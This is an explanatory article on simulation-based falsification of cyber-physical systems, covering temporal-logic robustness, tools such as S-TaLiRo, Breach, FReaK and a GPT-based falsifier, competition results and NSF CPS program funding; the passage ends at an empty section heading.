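# NSF Cyber-Physical Systems funding for falsification and simulation-based testing tools

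## What falsification is and what the NSF program funds

Falsification is an automated search for design errors in software-controlled machines. An engineer supplies a simulator of the machine and a requirement written in a formal language. A search program then runs the simulator repeatedly, changing the input each time, until a run violates the requirement or the program reaches its limit on simulations. Researchers have used the method on automatic transmissions, insulin pumps and a system that keeps F-16 fighters from hitting the ground. All of these are cyber-physical systems (CPS), machines in which software and a physical process interact. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, supported much of the American work on these tools, partly through its CPS grant program.

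### Why engineers search for failures

Makers of cars and medical devices often design on a computer before they build. In *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan describe this practice as joining three models. The plant model contains the physics, the controller model contains the embedded software, and the environment model contains assumptions about outside influences, such as wind, a driver's habits or a patient's meals. Together they form a closed loop in which the controller's output changes the physical state and the new state goes back to the controller. Simulation lets engineers try conditions that would be expensive to stage or unethical to test on a person. For example, an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically using a glucose sensor, can push blood glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre if it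 gives too much, and simulation can reveal that error without putting a patient at risk.

One simulation covers one input, though, and a driver can press a pedal in infinitely many ways. Engineers would prefer verification, a proof that every permitted input from every permitted starting state leads to acceptable behaviour. Falsification tries to show that the system can behave unacceptably, which takes only one bad input.

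Verifying safety often means determining reachability, which is whether a machine can get from its starting states to a dangerous one. For many classes of system, including some ordinary ones, reachability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan discuss timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks that all run at the same rate. Reachability is decidable for timed automata but becomes undecidable if even one clock can pause. For systems that move at a constant velocity inside each of several flat-sided regions, it is decidable with two variables but undecidable with three or more.

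Proofs remain possible for particular systems. A common method is to compute a set that certainly contains every state the machine can reach within some period, but may also contain states it can't reach. If the set contains no dangerous state, the machine is safe for that period. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the machine may never reach that state. Nonlinear physics and abrupt switching tend to make these sets imprecise, and a car with an automatic gearbox has both. These methods also need the system's equations, but an industrial model is often available only as a simulator. The simulator is typically a Python program or a diagram in the commercial modelling package Simulink, as *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) notes. Falsification only requires running the model, which engineers can do even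 if they can't restate it as mathematics.

### Turning a requirement into a number

A search program needs a requirement that it can check mechanically. Many engineers write a checking script for each requirement, but these scripts are hard to maintain and easy to get wrong. Engineers can instead write the requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about time. Its early version, from the late 1970s, dealt with true-or-false signals in discrete steps. Metric Temporal Logic (MTL) extended the idea to continuous time, but users first had to define true-or-false conditions on the signals. Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which began as a language for analog and mixed-signal circuits, lets users write conditions on real-valued signals, such as speed or temperature, directly in the formula.

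The two main operators are "always", written G for "globally", and "eventually", written F. The formula G[0,2](x > −1) is true of a run if x stays above −1 throughout the first two seconds, and F[1,2](x > 0.4) is true if x exceeds 0.4 at some moment between one and two seconds. The operators can also be nested. For example, G[0,10] F[1,3](x ≥ 0) requires that, for every moment in the first ten seconds, x is at least 0 at some point one to three seconds later. This is a natural way to require that a system keeps recovering in time.

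A true-or-false verdict is a poor guide for a search, since most runs of a decent design come out true and one true run looks like another. Robustness replaces the verdict with a margin. It is positive when the run satisfies the requirement and negative when the run violates it, and its size measures by how much. A few rules build it up from the parts of the formula:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
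| speed ≤ 120, at one moment | 120 minus the speed at that moment |
| not A | the robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| always A, over an interval | the lowest value for A in the interval |
| eventually A, over an interval | the highest value for A in the interval |

"Always" takes the minimum over time because one bad moment violates the requirement, and "eventually" takes the maximum because one good moment satisfies it. A formula of any length therefore gives each run a single number, its robustness. Bug-finding then means minimizing ρ(φ, M(x₀, u)) over all permitted starting states x₀ and input signals u, where ρ is robustness, φ is the requirement and M is the simulator. If the value drops below zero, the search has found a counterexample, an input whose simulation run violates the requirement.

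### A speed limit, worked through

The Automatic Transmission benchmark is a Simulink model of a car that researchers use as a standard test. The car starts at rest and drives for 50 seconds. The inputs are a throttle position between 0 and 100 and a brake value between 0 and 325, and the outputs are speed, engine speed and gear. One requirement is that the speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds, written as G[0,20](speed ≤ 120). The robustness of a run is 120 minus the peak speed in those 20 seconds.

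A throttle signal is a curve, so in principle the search covers infinitely many values. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues reduce each input to a list of ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake. These are the values at control points spaced evenly over the 50 seconds, with interpolation between them. Tools such as S-TaLiRo and Breach simplify the search in the same general way.

One input sets full throttle at the first three control points, no throttle at the other four, and no braking. The third point falls at about 16.7 seconds, so the throttle starts to close only near the end of the window. The car's speed peaks at 119.6 within the window, and robustness is about +0.4, a near miss. The speed passes 120 shortly after the 20-second mark, but the requirement no longer applies by then. A second input holds the throttle fully open at all seven points. The speed reaches 120.2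 at 20 seconds, so robustness is about −0.2 and this input is a counterexample. A true-or-false check would pass both the near miss and a car that never moved, whereas robustness is +0.4 for the near miss and +120 for the parked car.

Full throttle with no braking exceeds the limit by only 0.2, so the inputs that break this requirement occupy a small corner of the ten-dimensional input space. In the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, a competition for tools of this kind, uniform random sampling failed to find a violation in all ten runs, with up to 1,500 simulations allowed in each. FReaK, the best competitor on this requirement, found one in every run and needed 4.8 simulations on average. It fits a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the simulator, to the simulations so far and uses it to choose the next input.

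Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a large language model for the search instead, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini broke the limit with its first input in all ten runs. Their comparison of prompts with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, partly explains why. When the prompt contained only numbered inputs and robustness scores, GPT-5 nano needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one of ten runs. When the prompt also included the requirement and the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed", it succeeded in every run, after 1.4 simulations on average. A numerical optimizer doesn't use the meanings of these names, so it has to find the throttle's effect by trial.

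Robustness does not always guide the search well. The minimum and maximum operations, on top of a complicated simulator, give it kinks and sometimes many local minima, so falsification tools mostly use optimizers that need no derivatives. Requirements about the gear are even harder because gears are whole numbers. Robustness then takes only fixed values such as 0.5, and a small change in pedal position often does not change it.

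Requirements that mix units cause a different problem. Another requirement on the same car is that if the engine stays at or below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the speed must stay at or below 35 for the first four seconds. The rules for "not" and "and" give "if A then B" a robustness equal to the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B). Suppose the engine peaks at 3,400 rpm and the speed at 30. Then ρ(A) is −400, ρ(B) is +5, and the requirement scores +400. If the peak speed rises to 34, the score is still +400, although the car is much closer to breaking the speed condition. Speed does not affect the score until the search has brought the engine term down by nearly 400. ForeSee, another of the competition tools, addresses this by scoring only selected parts of a formula numerically and treating the rest as true or false.

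### Why a failed search is no proof

When a search ends without a counterexample, the requirement may hold, or the search may have missed a counterexample. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan call this outcome inconclusive, and the benchmark results support them. On AT51, one of the gear requirements, the language-model search found nothing in ten runs of up to 100 simulations each. FReaK found a counterexample in all ten of its runs, after 8.7 simulations on average. Random sampling found one in only one of ten runs, after 923 simulations. An engineer who had only the language-model tool and took its ten clean runs as evidence of safety would have missed the fault. On the F-16 benchmark, random sampling failed in all ten runs, while FReaK and GPT-5 mini each found a counterexample in the first simulation of every run.

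Control points also limit which inputs the search can test. If brake values are set only at 0, 25 and 50 seconds, with a smooth curve in between, no choice of the ten numbers can represent a driver who taps the brake at 10 seconds and lets go at 12, so even an exhaustive search of the box would miss that case.

### The CPS program

NSF established the CPS program in 2008 and opened it in 2013 to CAREER proposals, which are for early-career faculty. From 2009 to 2025 the program made 1,424 awards worth about $856 million, according to *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (NSF CPS) Program*, a set of slides for applicants by program officers Dubey, Sokolsky and Wachter. The average award was roughly $600,000. The total covers the whole field, of which testing tools are a small part, so it doesn't measure NSF's spending on falsification.

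In 2025 NSF ended the program's separate call for proposals. It merged the program with Smart and Connected Communities, which funded research with and for local communities and had made 560 awards worth about $302 million. The merged program is now part of a larger solicitation, NSF 25-543, *Computer and Information Science and Engineering* (2025), which covers eleven computing programs under one set of terms. A project can receive at most $1 million over at most four years, and NSF describes $150,000 to $250,000 a year as typical. A researcher may appear on at most two proposals across the eleven programs in any twelve months. Researchers can submit proposals at any time, with target dates in September and February. NSF plans to spend up to $280 million a year on up to 600 awards across the eleven programs, and the solicitation does not specify a share for cyber-physical systems.

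Applicants choose between a community-inspired track and a foundational track. The community-inspired track is for research that starts from the needs of a particular group of people. Falsification fits more naturally in the foundational track. NSF's *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (CPS)* lists safe learning, AI-enabled autonomy, and formal methods for verification and assurance, including for systems that integrate AI, among that track's areas of interest. Dubey and colleagues advise applicants to this track not to propose a domain application alone, since the results should be reusable across applications. A general search method meets that condition more easily than a test rig for one insulin pump.

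No replacement for these terms appears in NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026). Of the twelve opportunities there, the only one from the computing directorate is Expeditions in Computing, a separate program. More change is likely all the same. In September Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, wrote as the official performing the director's duties that NSF was consolidating and simplifying its funding opportunities and would make further announcements over the following weeks and months. NSF followed on October 8 with plans for new initiatives, among them an office to study how the agency reviews and funds research. The CPS program also dropped its meeting of grant holders for 2026 in favour of smaller events, as King (2026) reported in *Important 2026 CPS PI Meeting Information!*

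### What an award number shows

Researchers usually acknowledge NSF money by award number, and many of the numbers begin with letters such as CNS. These letters stand for Computer and Network Systems, formerly a division of NSF's computing directorate. NSF's *Catalog of Federal Domestic Assistance (CFDA) Numbers*, a chart from 2009, lists CNS among that directorate's divisions. The division ran several programs, and an archived NSF call for proposals includes two besides CPS, Computer Systems Research and Networking Technology and Systems. An award with a CNS number may therefore have come from the CPS program, but the number does not show that it did.

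A CPS-program award does not have to carry the CNS prefix. NSF's *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) Program Solicitation*, an early call, lists contacts from the engineering directorate as well as from CNS. The CNS division no longer exists. In a letter to computing researchers, NSF (2026) described a reorganization of the computing directorate into thematic sections, and cyber-physical research now belongs to the Cyber, Physical and Intelligent Systems section. The CNS prefix still appears in the acknowledgements of older papers.

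Other papers give only award numbers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, for example, thank NSF for awards 2237229 and 2448869 but don't name a program. Readers can find which program funded an award from its program element code, a four-digit number that NSF uses to identify the source of the funds, according to UNC's *nsf award search*.

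## S-TaLiRo, from its first NSF grants to its successors

S-TaLiRo, short for Systems Temporal Logic Robustness, is a falsification toolbox for Matlab, the commercial software that includes Simulink. Georgios Fainekos at Arizona State University and Sriram Sankaranarayanan at the University of Colorado Boulder developed it with colleagues, using NSF funding from 2010 onward. Three of the seven tools in the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition run on top of S-TaLiRo or reimplement it.

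### How the tool searches

A user gives S-TaLiRo a Simulink model, the permitted starting states and input ranges, and a requirement in MTL. The sampler picks a starting state and a set of control points, and Simulink runs the model on them. Another component, TaLiRo, computes the robustness of the run, which the sampler uses to choose the next input. If robustness drops below zero, the tool reports the run as a counterexample, which the engineer can examine in Simulink. If time runs out first, the tool returns the least robust run it found. Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues noted in *S-TaLiRo* (2011) that this run can still help an engineer decide where to search next.

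TaLiRo measures robustness as how far a run stays from the edge of the region of permitted outputs. The distance is negative if the run leaves the region.

The 2011 version offered two samplers, a Monte Carlo random walk and ant colony optimization. The random walk repeatedly tries a small change to the current input. In the standard form of this method, the walk always accepts a change that lowers robustness and accepts one that raises it from ρ to ρ′ with probability e^(−β(ρ′ − ρ)), where β is a positive constant. With β = 1, it would accept an increase from 2 to 3 about 37% of the time. These occasional increases let the search escape a local minimum. Ant colony optimization concentrates new samples around the best earlier ones. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) lists several later additions, including simulated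 annealing and genetic algorithms.

Annapureddy and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a model of a building with ten rooms and four heaters. There are 210 ways to place the heaters, and each can be on or off, so the model has 210 × 2⁴ = 3,360 discrete modes as well as ten continuous temperatures. Every room starts between 17 and 18 degrees and must stay above its own limit, which is between 13 and 14.5 degrees. The sampler searched over 14 numbers: the ten starting temperatures and the four control points that define the model's one input signal. It found a counterexample with robustness −0.429, meaning that at least one room fell below its limit.

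The test showed that the loop could handle a model with thousands of modes. It did not show how efficient the loop was, because Annapureddy and colleagues reported neither the number of simulations nor a comparison with random sampling. Still, there were few alternatives, since Breach, the only other public toolbox that computed robustness, could not yet falsify arbitrary Simulink models.

### What NSF paid for

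Four NSF awards to Fainekos at Arizona State add up to about $1 million.

| Award | Subject | Dates | Amount | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNS-1017074 | Statistical testing | 2010–2013 | $239,319 | Software and Hardware Foundations |
| CNS-1319560 | Gray-box testing | 2013–2017 | $265,998 | Computer Systems Research |
| 1350420 (CAREER) | Robustness-guided testing | 2014–2020 | $447,379 | Not identified |
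| I-Corps award | Verification framework | 2014–2015 | $50,000 | I-Corps |

The programs behind the 2010 and 2013 awards are inferred from the initials that begin their titles. Arizona State University's 2010 award, *Statistical Techniques for Verifying Temporal Properties of Embedded and Mixed-Signal Systems*, has the prefix SHF, for Software and Hardware Foundations. The university's 2013 award, *Gray box Testing of Complex Cyber-Physical Systems*, has the prefix CSR, for Computer Systems Research. Both have CNS numbers, but neither title indicates the CPS program. Sankaranarayanan's Colorado project *Formal Analysis of Man-Machine Interfaces to Cyber-Physical Systems* has the prefix "CPS: Small" on CPS-VO, a website for researchers in the field, but it concerned user interfaces, not S-TaLiRo.

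It is less clear which NSF program funded the CAREER award. Arizona State University's *Robustness Guided Testing and Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems* lists NSF as the funder without naming a program. Fainekos presented the project at meetings for CPS investigators in 2014 and 2017, and posted the later presentation under the award number (Fainekos, 2018). The CPS program had opened to CAREER proposals by then, so it may well have funded the award, but a presentation at its meeting doesn't prove that it did.

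For the 2010 award, Arizona State worked with Colorado, whose partner award was CNS-1016994. According to the abstract on Grantome, a website that republishes grant records, the researchers proposed to adapt rare-event simulation, a family of statistical methods from fields such as finance and queuing theory. They reasoned that harmful defects can go undetected in extensive simulation and then appear in use as rare events.

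When the project ended, the researchers reported two main applications to NSF. They said they had worked with Toyota engineers to find design and tuning errors in challenge problems that Ford had posed ten years earlier, and had used the method to analyse and design schedules for insulin pumps. They did not report whether any manufacturer changed a product as a result.

The 2013 award was for gray-box testing, which uses some knowledge of a system's equations as well as its simulator. A search can use that knowledge to calculate which change to the input will lower robustness, whereas black-box sampling relies on trial and error. According to the abstract on Grantome, the researchers planned to combine this kind of gradient descent with optimal control theory. The group later published a paper on local descent for falsification, which fits that plan.

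CPS-VO's *Robustness Guided Testing and Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems* sets out three aims for Fainekos's CAREER project: finite-time guarantees for randomized testing, methods for testing a system in parts, and a way to measure how closely a model matches another model or its own implementation.

In 2019 Fainekos said the major breakthrough was showing that engineers could express safety requirements for complex systems mathematically and test them. Arizona State University's *Enhancing the safety and reliability of smart technologies* (2019) also reports that the group was still working with Toyota and that several other, unnamed companies were using the group's tools. Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin said the group's research was a foundation for new tools at his organization. Fainekos still described industrial-scale use as a next step. The article does not mention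 finite-time guarantees.

### Putting a probability on a clean search

With a finite-time guarantee, an engineer could judge how much confidence to place in a limited number of clean simulations, meaning ones that find no violation. Under uniform random sampling, if a fraction p of all inputs violates the requirement, N independent samples all miss with probability (1 − p)^N. After 1,500 clean simulations, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.2%. The formula doesn't work for a guided search, because each input depends on the results of earlier ones.

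In *Part-X* (2021), Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, including Fainekos and Castillo-Effen, offered a way to estimate the fraction of inputs that violate a requirement while still guiding the search. Part-X divides the input space into regions, runs simulations in each and fits a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts robustness at untested points and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. If the model predicts with high confidence that a whole region satisfies or violates the requirement, Part-X classifies the region; otherwise, it divides the region further. Finally, it calculates the estimate with 95% confidence bounds.

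In the 2025 competition results, Part-X found a counterexample to the speed limit of 120 within 20 seconds (AT1) in all ten runs, after 34.9 simulations on average, and put the violating fraction between zero and 0.07%. For a limit on engine speed (AT2), it put the fraction between 9% and 18%.

Other results were less reassuring. For CCx, a requirement about the gaps between five cars driving in a line, Part-X found counterexamples in nine of ten runs, yet gave an upper bound of zero on the violating fraction. On the F-16 benchmark, it found no counterexample and again gave an upper bound of zero, while a different optimizer in the same toolbox found a counterexample in every run. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) publish these figures in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* but decline to analyse them in depth. The bounds may be zero because the violating regions are so small that the fitted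 models smooth them away.

Part-X therefore only partly meets the CAREER aim. It uses a limited number of simulations to compute a bound, but the bound can fail when violations are rare, and rare violations were the reason for the 2010 project. The CAREER award had ended before Part-X appeared. In the competition report, the Arizona State team acknowledges the defence research agency DARPA and three other NSF awards, two of them from the engineering directorate.

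### Ψ-TaLiRo and the 2025 competition

Part-X belongs to Ψ-TaLiRo, also written PSY-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo. Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues introduced the toolbox in *PSY-TaLiRo* (2021). The user passes a requirement, a system to test, an optimizer and a set of options to one function. The system can be any program that accepts inputs and returns a timed record of outputs, so the toolbox can test drone software or physical hardware as well as Simulink models. Because the optimizer is a separate part, researchers can replace it and keep everything else.

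In ARCH-COMP, each team runs its own tool ten times on every requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. The teams submit the inputs they found, and the organizers check most of them to confirm that they violate the requirements. The report gives each tool's falsification rate (successful runs out of ten) and the mean and median number of simulations in the successful runs. Computing time does not count because the teams use different machines.

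The mean number of simulations leaves out failed runs, so it can make an unreliable tool look better than it is. On AT6a, a requirement that limits a car's early speed if its engine stays at low revs, the tool ARIsTEO averaged 24.4 simulations and random sampling 74.4, but ARIsTEO failed in five runs and random sampling in none.

FReaK was the best competitor on 20 of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare, all with freely shaped inputs. On AT6b, a variant of AT6a, it needed 6.2 simulations on average, while ForeSee, the next best tool, needed 171.5. The exception was CC5, another car-following requirement, where ARIsTEO was the best competitor but random sampling did slightly better.

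FReaK runs a random simulation and fits a linear model to it. Because a plain linear model would describe a car badly, FReaK adds up to 20 nonlinear functions of the car's state that together change in a nearly linear way, a technique called Koopman linearization. It then computes which states the model can reach and solves for the least robust trajectory through them. FReaK runs the real simulator with the input for that trajectory and, if the requirement holds, refits the model with the new data. Much of FReaK's lead probably comes from fitting its model to the whole run, whereas S-TaLiRo's original samplers use a single number from each simulation.

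Khandait and colleagues did not name a winner. Some tools need tuning for each experiment, and not every team attempted every requirement. The results also depend on the permitted shape of the inputs. Random sampling almost never found a violation of the gear requirement AT51 with freely shaped inputs, but it found one in all ten runs, after 20.5 simulations on average, when the rules restricted inputs to a series of constant steps. Ψ-TaLiRo's main entry was also at a disadvantage because it used one budget of 1,500 simulations for all of a model's requirements together.

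Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show zero successes for random sampling on F-16 and three of the neural-network requirements with freely shaped inputs. Those zeros appear to be missing data rather than failures, because Khandait and colleagues state that random sampling has no results for these four.

Two of the benchmarks use neural network controllers. In the NN benchmark, a network keeps a magnet floating at a requested position. In SC, a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier inputs, regulates a steam condenser. The table shows how many of ten runs succeeded for FReaK and the language-model tool LLM-Falsifier, and the average number of simulations in the successful runs.

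| Requirement | What it demands | FReaK | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| NN | After an error above about 3%, the magnet settles within two seconds | 10 runs, 2.0 | 1 run, 97.0 |
| NNβ | The same, with a tolerance of about 4% | 10 runs, 30.9 | 0 runs |
| NNx | The magnet rises past 3.2, then settles near 2 | 10 runs, 192.3 | 10 runs, 1.0 |
| SC | Pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 in the last five seconds | 10 runs, 45.1 | 0 runs |

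FReaK was the only competitor to break SC. It did not enter in 2026, and none of that year's tools managed it.

### A language model as the sampler

In 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built LLM-Falsifier by replacing Ψ-TaLiRo's optimizer with a language model. Two NSF awards supported the work. The prompt contains up to ten recent inputs and their results, and the model replies with one new input for the simulator. The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and stopped after 100 simulations to save money.

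LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 of the 21 requirements, including two ties with FReaK. It broke six of them on the first simulation in every run. An ordinary optimizer has no information at that point, but the language model can already use the requirement and the signal names, as it did with the speed limit.

A language model can also work through the logic of a requirement. To violate the requirement AT6a, a driver must gain speed early while keeping the revs low. A smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote out this strategy in its reasoning before choosing an input. GPT-5 mini's reasoning is not public, so this example only suggests how that stronger model works.

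Other information in the prompt helped too. On AT6b, GPT-5 nano succeeded in five of ten runs when it saw only numbered inputs and scores. With the requirement and the signal names, it succeeded in nine but needed 50.7 simulations on average. Adding the car's speed and engine readings from earlier simulations lowered the average to 14.2, and every run succeeded. The full prompt, which also gives the moment that determined the robustness score, lowered it to 9.3. On CC5, though, adding the requirement and names cut the number of successful runs from ten to five. On NNx, GPT-5 nano succeeded immediately even with the bare prompt, so its success there didn't depend on names.

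The method had trouble with the neural-network controllers. On NN it did worse than random sampling, which succeeded in every run after an average of 38.6 simulations. The name of the magnet's target position gives little indication of which target changes the network handles badly. The cap of 100 simulations may also have hurt the method's performance. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes GLLMPro, a Finnish-funded tool that used the larger GPT-5 with up to 1,500 simulations and step-shaped inputs. It falsified NN and NNβ in all ten runs, after averages of 158 and 170 simulations respectively.

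Running fewer simulations does not always save time. On the transmission benchmark, each attempt with GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds. The method makes the most sense when the simulator is slow or expensive.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues do not discuss whether the language models had seen these benchmarks in training. The transmission benchmark dates from 2015, and the competition has published reports since 2017 and shares its models online. The comparison of prompts can't show whether the language models recognized the benchmarks, because removing the names makes it harder both to reason about a car and to recognize a familiar benchmark. Changing the numerical limits or testing on unpublished benchmark models would help separate these two effects. The competition's synthetic models, added in 2025, would be a better test than the transmission because they are newer and their outputs have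 uninformative names such as "b", but they appear only in the part of the competition with step-shaped inputs, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues left out.

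## Breach and the recovery of requirements from existing designs

A falsification tool needs a formal requirement to test a design against, and engineers often don't have one. *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2013) gives "better fuel-efficiency" and "resistance to turbulence" as typical examples of what designers write down. Old controllers may have no written requirements at all. Jin and colleagues used Breach, a Matlab toolbox by Alexandre Donzé, to infer the requirements that a finished design appears to satisfy.

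### From reachability to falsification

Breach grew out of Donzé's work with Oded Maler at Verimag, a computer science laboratory in Grenoble, France. The name comes from "Barbaric Reachability", according to *Simulation-Based and Data-Driven Reasoning for CPS* (Deshmukh, 2019), a talk given in Maler's memory. "Barbaric" refers to relying on simulation where a purist would want a mathematical proof.

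*Systematic Simulation using Sensitivity Analysis* (Donzé and Maler, 2007) proposed a way to cover infinitely many starting states with a limited number of simulations. The method simulates the system from a few starting states and calculates each run's sensitivity, meaning how far the later state shifts when the starting state shifts slightly. If the starting state moves by at most ε, the state at time t moves by at most about ‖s(t)‖ε, where s(t) is the matrix of sensitivities, and this bound defines a tube around each run. The system is safe if the tubes account for every starting state and none touches the dangerous region, and unsafe if any run enters that region. Otherwise, the method adds runs near the doubtful ones until it reaches a chosen precision.

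Donzé and Maler needed only one run to prove that a system with 50 variables avoids a dangerous region. When they moved the region slightly closer, the result was still uncertain after 25 runs at a coarse precision, but the method found a violation after 63 runs at a finer precision. The tubes are exact for linear systems like this one and approximate for nonlinear systems, where the error shrinks in proportion to ε².

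In *Parameter Synthesis for Hybrid Systems with an Application to Simulink Models*, Donzé, Krogh and Rajhans (2009) then used Breach on a Simulink model of a four-rotor helicopter that had to clear a hill. They mapped which combinations of initial speed and climbing thrust avoided a crash, using 3,642 simulations instead of the 262,144 needed for a full grid at the same resolution. But Breach had to extract the equations from code generated by Simulink, and the prototype could detect switching in only one type of block. It also varied quantities that stayed fixed during each simulation, not input signals that change over time. Donzé published a paper on the toolbox in 2010.

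In 2013, Jin and colleagues at UC Riverside, UC Berkeley and Toyota extended Breach to falsify arbitrary Simulink models. Their falsifier needs only the simulator's output. Each input is described by a set of parameters, which can include the height and timing of a step. Breach starts from several random settings of these parameters to widen the search. From each setting it runs Nelder-Mead, a local search that compares the robustness of a small group of trial points and moves the group towards lower values.

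### Who paid

In 2013, Jin and colleagues acknowledged one NSF award, CCF-1018057, which supported only Jin, then a doctoral student at Riverside. The prefix identifies NSF's Computing and Communication Foundations division but not the program. Toyota supported Donzé and Sanjit Seshia through a Berkeley research centre, and the Multi-Scale Systems Center, part of a Semiconductor Research Corporation program, also funded them.

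Jin had joined Toyota by the time of the journal version, *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2015). It acknowledges Toyota and the same semiconductor program, which DARPA co-sponsored, but no NSF award. NSF's acknowledged share of this work is therefore small, and neither paper mentions the CPS program.

### How mining works

Jin and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated car with a four-speed automatic transmission, much like the competition benchmark. A requirement that the car never exceed 120 mph or 4,500 rpm turned out to be false, but that result does not tell an engineer what the real limits are. To find them, the engineer replaces the two numbers with unknowns and writes a template:

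G(speed < π₁) and G(RPM < π₂)

Suppose the first simulation peaks at 90 mph and 3,800 rpm. Breach sets the limits π₁ and π₂ just above those peaks, which gives the strongest requirement the run satisfies. A falsifier then searches for an input that violates that requirement. If it finds a run that reaches 130 mph and 4,600 rpm, Breach adds this counterexample to its collection and raises both limits to accommodate it. The loop repeats until the falsifier finds no counterexample, and the last candidate becomes the mined requirement.

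For this car, the loop found limits of about 155 mph and 4,858 rpm. These are easy to check because the car reaches both maximums when the driver holds the throttle fully open. In 2015, Jin and colleagues repeated the search with different settings and got almost exactly the same limits every time. Mining took 120 simulations with one number describing the input and one random start, and 2,362 with four numbers and ten starts.

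Breach looks for limits that the recorded runs satisfy but would violate if the limits were slightly tighter, for example if a speed limit were lowered by 0.1 mph. A requirement that the car never exceed 500 mph is true but too loose to be useful to an engineer. Simply maximizing robustness would favour such loose limits, since a higher speed limit always leaves a larger margin.

Finding those values is fast when the template is monotonic, meaning that changing an unknown in one direction can only make the requirement easier to satisfy. For example, a car that never exceeds 100 mph also never exceeds 101. Breach can therefore test the middle of the permitted range, discard half of it and repeat. If two unknowns each have 2,000 possible values, two binary searches need about 22 checks in total, whereas a full grid needs four million. The checks use stored runs, so they require no new simulations.

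Some templates have many tight answers, so the engineer has to choose which unknown matters more. One such template states that the car cannot reach 100 mph within τ seconds while the engine stays below π rpm. When Jin and colleagues gave priority to time, they found that the car needed about 12.2 seconds to reach 100 mph. When they gave priority to engine speed, they found that the car could stay below 3,278 rpm but needed about 50 seconds.

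Not every template is monotonic, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether one is. Jin and colleagues use Z3, an automated solver for logical formulas, to look for a signal that satisfies the template at one value and violates it at a larger one. If Z3 proves that no such signal exists, a larger value never makes the requirement harder to satisfy, and binary search is valid. A second query checks the opposite direction. Z3 proved that all three transmission templates were monotonic. Breach can also mine other templates, but less efficiently.

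Jin and colleagues first used S-TaLiRo as the falsifier and then compared it with their own, Breach. On the template for maximum speed and engine speed, S-TaLiRo needed 255 simulations and Breach needed 496. On the 100 mph template with priority on engine speed, S-TaLiRo needed 9,519 and Breach needed 709. The comparison favoured Breach because the researchers had tailored its inputs, for example by ruling out braking and accelerating at the same time, but not S-TaLiRo's.

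### A bug in a diesel engine controller

The second case study in 2013 was an experimental controller for the air supply of a diesel engine, in a Simulink model with more than 4,000 blocks. The inputs were the fuel injection rate and the engine speed, and the output was the pressure in the intake manifold, which feeds air to the cylinders. Jin and colleagues applied a sudden step in fuel injection at constant engine speed and mined the highest pressure that followed. S-TaLiRo found simulations that exceeded the first seven candidate limits but none that exceeded the eighth. The whole search took 7,000 simulations and 13 hours.

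They then mined a requirement for how quickly the pressure settles near its target. The template was G[τ,∞)(|x| < π), where x is the difference from the target, τ is the settling time and π bounds the remaining error. The designers cared most about a short settling time, provided that the error stayed within 10% of the signal's amplitude. After four rounds, τ had moved almost to the end of the simulation and the error was still too large, because the falsifier had found a run in which the pressure kept oscillating.

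The designers had not expected this and confirmed that it was a real bug. Jin and colleagues traced it to a wrong value in a lookup table, a list of precomputed numbers that saves the controller calculation time. To search for the oscillation directly, an engineer would have had to guess its size, frequency and starting time, none of which the settling template required. The template did require the designers' 10% tolerance, because mining describes what a design does, and a person still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

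The designers corrected the error and simplified the model to about 3,000 blocks. In 2015, Jin and colleagues mined the new version's settling behaviour with 100,828 simulations over about nine hours, and the oscillation did not reappear. They withheld the pressure values for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't judge how severe the original fault was.

### When a mined requirement is false

The loop stops when the falsifier finds no counterexample, but one may still exist, so a mined requirement may be false. Jin and colleagues accept this, but argue that if extensive simulation has found no violation of a requirement, it is probably close to the true one and so still useful.

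Their own results support this argument for some templates better than for others. The limits on speed and engine speed barely changed with the search settings. The third transmission template asks how long the car stays in second gear after shifting into it, and here the answer depended heavily on how much searching they did:

| Random starts | Simulations | Mined minimum time in second gear |
|---|---|---|
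| 5 | 77 | 1.05 seconds |
| 100 | 243 | 0.137 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1,246 | 0.059 seconds |

The first requirement was wrong by a factor of about 18, and nothing in that search would have revealed the error. The local searches get stuck because robustness is a poor guide for gear requirements. Only wider random sampling helped, and the last value may still be too high. An engineer can test a mined requirement by repeating the search with a larger budget and checking whether the values change, although stable values do not prove that the requirement is true.

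The recovered requirements also depend on the choice of template and inputs. Breach finds the numerical values in a template formula but does not generate the formula itself, so it can't discover a kind of behaviour that no template covers. The diesel results, for example, apply only to a step change in fuel injection at constant engine speed.

### Use in industry

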